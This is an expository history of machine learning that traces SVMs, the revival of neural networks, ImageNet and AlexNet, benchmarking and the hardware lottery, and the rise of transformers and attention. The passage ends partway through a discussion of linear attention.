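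The convolutional network's lead in 2003 came partly from better distortions, which stretched each training digit to imitate unsteady handwriting. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) lists an error rate of 0.67 percent for an SVM trained with elastic distortions, so in a fairer comparison the network misread about 27 fewer digits in 10,000. LeNet-5 also needed only about 400,000 multiplications to read a digit, while an ordinary SVM needed about 14 million. A compressed SVM, however, needed only 650,000 and still had an error rate of 1.1 percent, and training LeNet-5 took two or three days on a workstation.

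### The bets between Jackel and Vapnik

In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik made two bets about neural networks, each for a dinner. Hinton showed the document in his lecture and described its terms. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large neural networks trained with back-propagation worked well on large datasets, meaning there would be a theory with definite conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that there wouldn't be, but added that he would still win if he found the theory himself. In the second bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks.

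Both men lost the bet they had proposed. No such theory had appeared by 2000, and in 2005 companies were still using the networks. Bengio and LeCun mention commercial systems that read bank cheques and handwriting on tablet computers. Hinton thought both men had missed the real obstacle, a lack of fast enough computers and large enough datasets. The first bet also shows how much people in the field valued theory, since they thought networks that already worked well still needed an explanation.

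### Did reviewers shut out neural networks?

*Topics over Time* (Wang and McCallum, 2006) documents the shift in research topics at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, using the full text of 2,326 papers from its first 17 years. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 50 topics and estimated each topic's share over time. The early conferences gave more space to neural networks and analog circuits, and the later ones to SVMs, optimisation and probability. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, rose and fell during the 1990s while Markov models took over their role. Because these shares cover only published papers, they don't show what reviewers rejected or whether researchers changed methods willingly. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) also tracks neural networks, through citations, but compares them with symbolic AI, so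 its counts cannot show how far SVMs displaced them.

Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the organisers of NIPS had pointed out in 2000 that the phrase "neural network" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while SVMs, Bayesian networks and "variational methods" were positively correlated with it. This remark is the written source for a stronger claim, often repeated but anecdotal, that the phrase itself was enough to get a paper rejected. Platt, one of the co-authors, had devised a popular algorithm for training SVMs, so the group were not simply partisans of neural networks. Still, their report is second-hand and gives no figures. Even an exact correlation would not prove bias, because a popular older method may attract more weak papers than a new one.

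The best evidence about individual papers is LeCun's 2012 letter, which became public, withdrawing a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled the parts of a scene. LeCun wrote that the network beat all published results on three standard datasets, and that reviewers had faulted the system for learning all its features. This is LeCun's side of the dispute, but ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper the same year.

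Other cases rest on memory. In his Turing Award lecture in 2019, Hinton recalled that NIPS had rejected one of his papers in 2007 because it had already accepted another on deep learning. He also said that in 2009 a reviewer told Yoshua Bengio that papers on neural networks had no place at ICML. Both stories are plausible, but the people behind them felt unfairly treated and had since been proved right. The proceedings of NIPS 2006 included papers on training deep networks from both Bengio's and LeCun's groups, so the conference was not closed to the subject.

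SVMs cannot account for all the hostility to neural networks either. Communications of the ACM reports that many people were already suspicious of neural networks when Bengio and LeCun entered graduate school in the 1980s. Neural networks also remained in use outside machine learning research. Hinton recalled that psychologists still used back-propagation widely in the late 1990s, as did companies looking for credit card fraud. The evidence supports some crowding out at a few prestigious conferences, which gave more of their limited slots to other methods, but nobody has measured how much of the decline in neural network research this explains.

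### The problem of scale

Training an SVM involves the kernel value of every pair of examples. For the 60,000 training examples in MNIST, the table of these values, called the kernel matrix, has 3.6 billion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 14.4 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer in 1998. The neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was trained on roughly 1.2 million images. A kernel matrix for that many examples would have 1.44 trillion entries and take up 5.8 terabytes.

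Supporters of SVMs could fairly reply that nobody needs to store the whole matrix. Platt's 1998 algorithm adjusts two coefficients at a time and calculates matrix entries as needed. Other methods process examples one by one, or replace the matrix with a much smaller approximation. Storage was therefore a weaker objection than the matrix's size suggests. Time was a greater problem, because doubling the number of examples quadruples the number of pairs. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that the newer solvers helped, but pointed out that the number of support vectors also tends to grow with the data, which makes the finished classifier slower.

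Even the computing time was not entirely impractical by 2012. Half of the 1.44 trillion entries are duplicates, and calculating the rest for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 220 million billion arithmetic operations. A graphics chip performing a trillion operations a second would finish in about two and a half days. Real training would take longer because solvers revisit many entries, but the larger question is whether the resulting classifier would have been any good.

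### Templates and learned features

Bengio and LeCun argued that it would not. They described an SVM with a Gaussian kernel as little more than an improved template matcher, because it compares each new image as a whole with stored examples. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A Gaussian kernel gives useful information only about images close to a stored example.
2. Pictures of one object vary in many ways, including its position, size and angle and the lighting.
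3. The stored examples must cover the combinations of these variations. If each example covers a tenth of the range of one variation, six independent variations require 10⁶, or a million, examples.
4. A network with several layers can learn parts and edges that many images share, so it does not need to see every combination.

They tested this on photographs of toys in five categories, such as animals and trucks. The test photographs showed different toys from the training photographs. A harder version shifted and rotated the toys, placed them in front of cluttered backgrounds, and added a sixth category containing only background.

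| Test | Training image pairs | SVM | Convolutional network | SVM using the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds | 24,300 | 11.6% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Cluttered backgrounds | 291,600 | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

The SVM finished training on all 291,600 pairs, so a solver running out of memory does not explain its high error rate on the cluttered pictures. It also took nearly twice as much computing time to train as the network. When the researchers replaced the network's last layer with an SVM, the combination beat both methods, which suggests that the SVM's errors came from working on raw pixels and not from the wide-margin classifier itself.

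The comparison put SVMs at a disadvantage, because computer vision researchers rarely applied them to raw pixels. They designed features by hand, such as counts of edges in each direction, and then trained an SVM on those. Bengio and LeCun called this strategy "defeatism" because every new task needed new features, although they conceded that it often gave quick results with little labelled data. They called it "denial" to believe that a Gaussian kernel is all one needs because it can approximate any function. The theorem is correct, but it does not limit how many examples the approximation takes. LeCun (2010) still complained in his lecture slides that the field "oscillates between defeatism and denial".

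### Was the preference reasonable?

In the late 1990s, the difference in accuracy between SVMs and convolutional networks on handwritten digits was small enough to be due to chance, and SVMs were easier to use and had better theory. Adding layers to other kinds of neural networks rarely helped. Bengio and LeCun, who advocated deep networks, wrote that until shortly before 2007, studies often found them no better than shallow ones, and sometimes worse. A student with a dataset of a few thousand examples had little reason to choose a neural network.

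The case for SVMs in image recognition weakened after 2003, as convolutional networks took the lead on digits and then won clearly on the photographs of toys. Researchers could still reasonably doubt that the results would carry over to ordinary photographs, but the evidence justified work by more than a few groups. Software was one practical obstacle. Simard and colleagues thought engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were complicated to program, and published a simpler way to implement them, but SVM users could already download free, reliable programs.

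The early choice led at most to what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, because nobody in 1998 could have known how much neural networks would improve with larger datasets and faster chips. Hinton estimated that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Suitable graphics chips became available in 2007 and the ImageNet collection only in 2009, so more interest in neural networks could have brought the breakthrough in image recognition forward by perhaps a few years. It could also have led more people to learn methods that only a handful of groups knew how to use well by 2012.

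## The return of neural networks, 2006 to 2015

In the early 2000s only a few laboratories still specialised in neural networks for recognising images and speech. They included Hinton's in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, LeCun's in New York and Jürgen Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland. Interest revived in 2006 because of a new way to train a network one layer at a time, which researchers later mostly abandoned. By 2015 neural networks with many layers, by then called deep learning, dominated machine learning.

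### How the minority survived

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports small groups of researchers working on long-term questions, started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it, and LeCun, Bengio and several neuroscientists joined. CIFAR gave members modest research funds that did not depend on an annual benchmark score. It also paid for regular meetings and summer schools, where students could meet other people who took neural networks seriously.

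In December 2007 the group also held its own workshop on deep learning, alongside NIPS but outside the official programme. In 2013 LeCun and Bengio helped start a separate conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers already knew the methods. Within a few years it was one of the field's three leading conferences, with ICML and NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018).

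CIFAR probably helped more by keeping the group together than by supporting its members' employment, since Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all had university posts. Schmidhuber's laboratory, which was outside the programme, was winning image recognition contests by 2011, so neural networks would probably have returned without CIFAR, though perhaps with fewer people trained to use them.

### Training one layer at a time

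Back-propagation worked poorly in deep networks because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of its S-shaped activation function, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are 1, a signal that passes back through five layers keeps at most 0.25⁵, or about a thousandth, of its size, so the first layers barely learn.

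In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006), Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov gave each layer a useful starting point before back-propagation began. This pretraining took the first three of these steps:

1. Train the first layer on images without labels, until its units can roughly reconstruct each image from their own outputs.
2. Fix those weights, run every image through the layer and treat the outputs as new data.
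3. Train the second layer on that data in the same way, then the third.
4. Add an output layer and adjust all the weights together by back-propagation, using labelled images.

The rule in the first step compares the real images with the reconstructions. Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are on together in 60 percent of the real images but only 40 percent of the reconstructions. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.02, which makes the reconstructions more like the real images.

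On the MNIST digits, a network with three hidden layers trained in this way had an error rate of 1.2 percent. The best comparable SVM had 1.4 percent, and the best ordinary back-propagation network 1.6 percent. None of the three used information about which pixels were neighbours. The gap between the first two was 20 digits in 10,000, which could be due to chance, but deep networks had at least matched SVMs. The method also appealed to a field that valued theory, because in a companion paper Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proved that, under certain conditions, each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability the model gives to its training data.

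Pretraining turned out to be less necessary than it had seemed. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory used ordinary back-propagation to train a network with five hidden layers and about 12 million weights. They ran it on a graphics chip, continually generated newly distorted digits for training, and reached an error rate of 0.35 percent on MNIST. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio replaced the S-shaped curve with a simpler function, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Its slope is 1 for an active unit, so it doesn't shrink the error signal. With enough labelled data, these networks did as well without pretraining as with it.

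Pretraining remained useful where labels were scarce, but its main contribution was to persuade people to try deep networks again. Developers of large language models later used the term "pretraining" for a different procedure, in which they train the whole network at once to predict text.

### Graphics chips and ImageNet

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Graphics chips, developed for video games, can do many of these multiplications at the same time. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a graphics chip trained large networks up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. The time needed to train a network with 100 million weights fell from several weeks to about a day.

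Large networks also needed many labelled examples. ImageNet, which a team led by Fei-Fei Li presented in 2009, eventually contained more than 14 million labelled photographs. The team hired the labellers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) says that this let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, and that a university could not otherwise have afforded the project.

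Many researchers doubted that a dataset as large as ImageNet was worth having. Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) quotes Jia Deng, the lead author of the ImageNet paper, who remembered people asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before they could recognise one well. The established contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet's contest began that year as a side event to PASCAL VOC, with 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images.

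### The 2012 contest

Each program in the ImageNet contest could name five possible categories for a photograph, and its top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which none of the five was right. In September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, which had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent on the 100,000 test photographs. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that combined several kinds of hand-designed features, had 26.2 percent.

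Dotan and Milli give AlexNet's error as 16.4 percent, which is also correct. Krizhevsky and his colleagues got that figure by averaging five networks trained only on the contest's training images. They got 15.3 percent by adding two more networks they had first trained on other ImageNet photographs.

AlexNet had a design very similar to a network LeCun built in 1989. Koch and Peterson consider size the important difference. LeCun's network had about 10,000 weights, and AlexNet had 60 million. Krizhevsky also used the simpler output function and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards sold for gaming.

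| Year | Winning method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, 8 layers | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Convolutional networks, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Convolutional networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6% |

By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. Companies reacted even faster. In 2013 Google hired Hinton and his two students, and Facebook hired LeCun to start a research laboratory.

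### Why this result changed minds

Dotan and Milli point out that Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, without a comparable effect. Deep networks had also sharply cut the error rate in speech recognition in 2011. Sceptics could regard each result as a special case, but ImageNet covered 1,000 kinds of animals and everyday objects. Sutskever thought that anyone who did really well on it could solve image recognition in general.

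The size of the margin also made the result hard to dispute. AlexNet beat the 2011 winner by 10.5 percentage points. Hand-designed features had improved by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and the 2012 runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner. The organisers kept the test labels hidden, so nobody could attribute the result to tuning on the test images. Other laboratories could test the method themselves because Krizhevsky released his code and the hardware was cheap.

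Bourlard and his colleagues had warned in the 1990s that a new method would usually start with a higher error rate than an established one. AlexNet avoided this problem partly because it replaced the whole system, from raw pixels to final answer, so it did not have to fit parts designed for a different method. The contest was also only two years old, so its regular entrants had had little time to tune their systems, and its large training set suited a method that kept improving with more data. In terms of Arthur's model, the jump in accuracy was larger than the advantage the older methods had from tools and experience.

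This fits David's definition of escape from lock-in through an outside shock. Machine learning researchers had not paid to develop graphics chips, and ImageNet depended on photographs that people had posted online for other reasons. But the shock helped neural networks first because a few groups already knew how to train them.

### How researchers adapted

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, tracking their papers at the two conferences until 2022. For each researcher and year, they used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the researcher's earlier ones. This gave a persistence score from 0 to 100, which averaged about 41. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference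 that year.

Before 2013, persistence had no clear relationship with impact. Afterwards, in years when a researcher's persistence was 20 points higher, their papers ranked about 4 percentile points lower in citations. The same difference in persistence was also associated with about 0.6 more papers a year. These comparisons are between different years of the same person's career and adjust for the number and standing of co-authors.

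The most productive researchers changed direction least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence, whereas earlier citations made almost no difference. Members of established teams also adapted more slowly. Researchers with less standing therefore had an opportunity even while the leading figures were still publishing. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues had earlier found that outsiders moved into a field after its stars died.

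Most researchers changed their work moderately. In an earlier version of their study, Bao and colleagues reported the largest gains in impact at 25 to 50 percent overlap with previous work, but their 2026 revision finds that impact kept rising as overlap fell further. Larger changes also meant fewer papers, so moderate change may have been a compromise between output and citations.

The citation penalty is fairly small, and the full model accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in impact. Only about half of the researchers published often enough to enter the main analysis, which also lost anyone who moved to other conferences. Citations also partly reflect a topic's popularity, since even a sound paper on SVMs in 2016 had fewer potential readers than one on deep learning. Bao and colleagues tested whether the popularity of topics or the loss of researchers from the sample could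 explain their findings, and concluded that neither did.

### Did AI research become narrower?

An anonymous researcher interviewed by Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, compared the enthusiasm for neural networks to "discovering a hammer in your toolbox and then hitting everything with it". Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tried to measure this narrowing. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before publication, and picked out those on AI. A program identified topics from the wording, as in the 2006 study of NIPS papers, and they kept about 550 after removing generic ones. They then measured the diversity of the topics in three main ways:

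- *Balance* is high when papers are spread evenly over topics.
- *Rao-Stirling diversity* also considers how different the topics are. For every pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results.
- *Weitzman diversity* arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the distances at which the branches join. It ignores how many papers each topic has.

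Suppose a field has three topics: neural networks for images, neural networks for translation, and symbolic reasoning. The distance between the first two is 0.2, and each is 0.8 from the third. Symbolic reasoning then shrinks from a third of the papers to 4 percent, while the other two grow to 48 percent each.

| Measure | Equal shares | Shares of 48%, 48% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (1 minus the sum of the squared shares) | 0.67 | 0.54 |
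| Rao-Stirling | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Weitzman | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Weitzman measure would fall only if symbolic reasoning disappeared completely.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and more smoothly. Some versions of the analysis showed a decline towards the end, but the data ended in August 2020. The main result is therefore that diversity stopped growing rather than collapsed. In its first few years, deep learning may have made research more varied, as people applied it to new problems.

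Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015 and found that those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations and computing infrastructure, and did less on health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. The comparison of individual organisations was less conclusive, as only three of twelve estimates of the company effect on balance and Rao-Stirling diversity differ clearly from zero. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions.

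Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. They still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic, year and the size of the collaboration. Companies could therefore have influenced what others studied, but the study did not test this. Klinger and colleagues also accept that some diversity may be unhelpful, for instance when academics keep using an old method because they lack the skills or equipment for a better one.

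*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) puts the turning point earlier than previous measurements. Zhou and colleagues sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when one topic has nearly all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose, which they suggest may be due to deep learning.

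The two studies disagree about the years from 2012 to 2017, probably in part because they cover different papers. In the collection used by Klinger and colleagues, 94 percent of the AI papers were published after 2012, so it provides little evidence about the field before deep learning. Zhou and colleagues included journals that had long published work on expert systems and fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth. Both studies are consistent with some concentration after 2017, but neither shows whether older topics lost researchers or just grew more slowly.

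Koch and Peterson come closer to answering this with a count of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while those on other methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson describe this as crowding out, but a level count is no evidence that the older methods lost researchers overall. Together with the career study, their count suggests that people who kept using older methods could still publish but attracted less attention.

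Khanbayov and Kurban found a similar pattern more recently in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). The number of papers at five leading conferences rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, neural machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, while work on large language models has grown more than tenfold.

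### Benchmarking and the "epistemic monoculture"

Koch and Peterson blame the concentration on deep learning partly on the way AI researchers judge their work. They interviewed 45 people, including former DARPA managers, and argue that benchmarking created an "epistemic monoculture", a research community organised around one approach and one standard of success. Their argument runs as follows:

1. DARPA's shared tasks made accuracy on a test the main measure of progress.
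2. When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to start from the leading method and make a small change.
3. After 2012, larger networks and datasets reliably gave better scores.
4. Larger networks needed data and computing power that only a few companies had, so these companies gained more influence over research.
5. Companies preferred the predictable gains from scale to riskier research on other methods.

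An Apple scientist described adding data and computation as "the path of least resistance", because the gains might diminish but were guaranteed. Large technology companies had the budgets to do this. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. The datasets used for testing also come largely from a few institutions. In an interview published by AIhub, researchers who had examined about 400 institutions said that datasets from about 12 of them accounted for at least half of all dataset use.

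Other standards lost importance. Machine learning papers once often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and shows which methods learn well from little data. Tables of final scores have largely replaced it. In 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize for a 2007 paper on training kernel methods efficiently, they compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun replied that avoiding successful methods because they lack a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you lost them somewhere else.

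Koch and Peterson write that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave outside funders control of the agenda, and largely because of this. A common standard let researchers compare methods quickly and drop the weak ones. Koch and Peterson do not present the monoculture as a failure, but they think it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture produces knowledge better than freely chosen research. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* likewise accepts many of the ethical objections to benchmarks but treats it as undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress.

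Koch and Peterson's own history shows that benchmarking alone was not enough to create a monoculture. Researchers had competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and SVMs, Bayesian models, decision trees and neural networks all had periods of success. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that these methods had similar accuracy while data and computing power were limited. Researchers concentrated on one method once it could use much more of both. A benchmark also let neural network researchers prove a sceptical majority wrong. A later version of the argument, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, therefore emphasises how benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded large networks for their accuracy, and these networks were so hard to understand that it became harder to judge them in any other way.

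### The values in the choice of test

Dotan and Milli object to describing the change as simple progress. They argue that the 2012 contest convinced researchers both that deep learning worked and that they should compare methods using large datasets and powerful computers. Comparing methods this way favours deep learning. One method may be better with 1,000 examples and another with a million, so the number of examples can decide which method wins.

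That choice also affects people outside the contest. If progress requires expensive computing, rich companies gain power over research, and training uses more energy. If it requires data about people, those people may lose some privacy. Dotan and Milli conclude that researchers who accept these conditions are making a value judgement, even if they think they are only comparing accuracy. Dotan and Milli also recognise that many people would reject some ways of raising accuracy, such as using a person's race to predict whether they will commit another crime.

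Although no ranking of methods is neutral between all purposes, it does not follow that researchers chose badly in 2012. For someone who wanted a program to recognise photographs and had a million labelled examples, AlexNet was far better than its rivals. The objection about concentrated power was also weaker then, when a university group could build the winning system with two gaming graphics cards, but it became stronger as costs rose. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, compared with about every two years before.

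## Transformers, 2017 to 2026

By 2016 the best translation systems read a sentence with a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the transformer, a design without recurrence, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Within a few years nearly every large language model used it, and researchers had adapted it to images, speech and protein structures. Since 2024 many developers have replaced part of it with mechanisms that need less computation, some of which descend from the recurrent networks the transformer displaced.

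### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In a transformer, every token can draw directly on every earlier one through attention. The network uses learned weights to calculate three new lists for each token: a query, a key and a value. It searches by comparing one token's query with the keys of the others, and it retrieves their values in proportion to how well the keys match. The formula is

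Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*.

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. *QK*ᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose a model is processing the third token of "Maria thinks she". The query for "she" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so *d* is 4 and √*d* is 2. To keep the example short, each value is a single number:

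| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
| thinks | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| she | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.00 |

The output for "she" is 7.14, and most of it comes from "Maria". A layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own learned weights. It then passes every token separately through an ordinary neural network. Large models stack dozens of these layers.

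The drawback of attention is that long inputs require a lot of computation and memory. An input of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion query-key pairs per head and layer, or about half that in language models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Doubling the input length quadruples the number of pairs. While generating text, the model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. With 60 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number, 100,000 tokens take up about 25 gigabytes.

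### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text, and 100,000 tokens take only 100,000 updates. But the network can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, so most of a graphics chip's arithmetic units sit idle. Information from the first token also has to survive hundreds of updates. During training, the whole text is already available, so a transformer can process all the tokens together in a few large multiplications. It has to go one token at a time only when it generates new text.

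Like AlexNet, the transformer avoided the early drop in scores that Bourlard and his colleagues had warned about. In English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Google's best combination of recurrent networks had scored 26.3 and taken about eight times as much computation to train. In English-to-French translation, a single transformer reached 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Sasha Rush, who worked on an open-source translation program at the time, told the CS224U podcast in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022) that the transformer was obviously useful right away, although he could not have foreseen how far it would spread.

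Transformers also improved predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. Doubling the computation therefore cut the loss by about 3.4 percent, and a thousandfold increase cut it by about 29 percent. Recurrent networks predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

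On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind put the gain at around 5 percent per doubling and consider it a modest return for so much hardware. But a company about to spend heavily on one training run may value a small, predictable gain more than a large, uncertain one.

### What entrenched the transformer

Chip makers were already designing hardware to multiply large tables of numbers, and transformers gave them more reason to. Programmers then wrote faster code for attention. FlashAttention, released in 2022, gives the same results as the standard calculation but moves much less data in and out of the chip's main memory. Laboratories also learned which learning rates, starting weights and data mixtures kept large transformers stable during training. Developers of a different design could use some of this knowledge, but they would have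 to test how much of it still applied.

In a 2022 talk, Rush reviewed five years of research and concluded that nothing important had changed in the transformer's core. Code from 2017 would still have looked familiar. He expected developers to stay cautious because a very large model takes years of planning. He also described a loop in which hardware makers build for the transformer because it works, which makes other designs harder to explore. In Arthur's terms, each new adopter made the transformer more valuable to the next, partly through chips that no single research group could afford to develop.

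### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains how an idea can win because of the available hardware and software instead of its own merits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers can test an idea only with the machines and programs they have.
2. A new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. It pays off only if its use lasts more than about three years.
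3. Manufacturers therefore design chips for methods that already have paying customers.
4. An unusual idea runs slowly on these chips and gets poor results, so researchers may take it for a bad idea.
5. It then attracts too few users to justify better hardware or software.

Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer he designed in 1837 but never built, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Later engineers had to rediscover many of his ideas. A more recent example is neural networks, which ran badly on ordinary processors because these run instructions one at a time and fetch data through a narrow channel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

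Software can have the same effect. LISP and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program. Hooker thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because these languages suited it.

For several decades, researchers could mostly ignore hardware because general-purpose processors kept getting faster for everyone. As that progress slowed, manufacturers turned to specialised chips, which Hooker argues make it more expensive to try anything unusual.

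The main modern example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017. Ordinary convolutional networks cope poorly with rotated objects and with how parts fit together. In a capsule network, a small group of units represents each part and details such as its position and angle. The network uses each part to predict the position of the whole object, then strengthens the connections between parts whose predictions agree. Hooker cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who reported in 2019 that these operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Both kinds of chip are built around large, regular multiplications.

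This is good evidence that the hardware made capsule networks hard to study, but not that they would have beaten convolutional networks on better hardware, which Hooker acknowledges is hard to know. Hooker expected chip makers to add support for some techniques that ran badly in 2020, such as deleting individual weights from a trained network, because researchers already agreed that these techniques were useful. Unsuitable hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle for ideas whose value nobody has yet demonstrated.

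Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg share Hooker's worry but also set out the opposing case. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that the methods that make best use of growing computing power always win in the end. On this view, the success of neural networks had little to do with luck. The transformer's origins partly support this view. Vaswani and his colleagues wanted a design that could process tokens in parallel, so its fit with graphics chips was deliberate. But they could only design for the chips that existed, and a method that needed different chips would not have had that advantage.

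### What breaks when code moves to other chips

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker (2023), measured some of what researchers lose when they leave the usual combination of hardware and software. They took about 65 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries, including the 20 most used and a random sample of the rest. They ran each library's own tests on a graphics chip and on a TPU.

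| Library | Functions failing partly or completely on the graphics chip | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Even among the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. One that sorts numbers took 0.16 milliseconds on the graphics chip and 948 on the TPU. By contrast, 56 of the 61 functions from JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU. Popular functions were no more portable than rare ones, and a newer graphics chip made almost no difference to the failure rates.

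These figures describe software from 2022 and 2023 and cover individual functions, not whole programs. A real program can spread some fixed overhead over many operations, so users may have seen smaller slowdowns. Both types of chip in the comparison also suit neural networks. The comparison supports Hooker's claim that researchers cannot move freely between tools, but it doesn't measure how many good ideas this has held back.

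### Cheaper memory and the recall problem

The main alternatives to attention return to a fixed-size memory. In linear attention, the model multiplies each token's value by its key and adds the result to one shared table. Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one. After the key (1, 0) stores the value 5 and the key (0, 1) stores 8, the memory is (5, 8), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. A third token stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8), so the memory becomes (11, 16), and the query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5.

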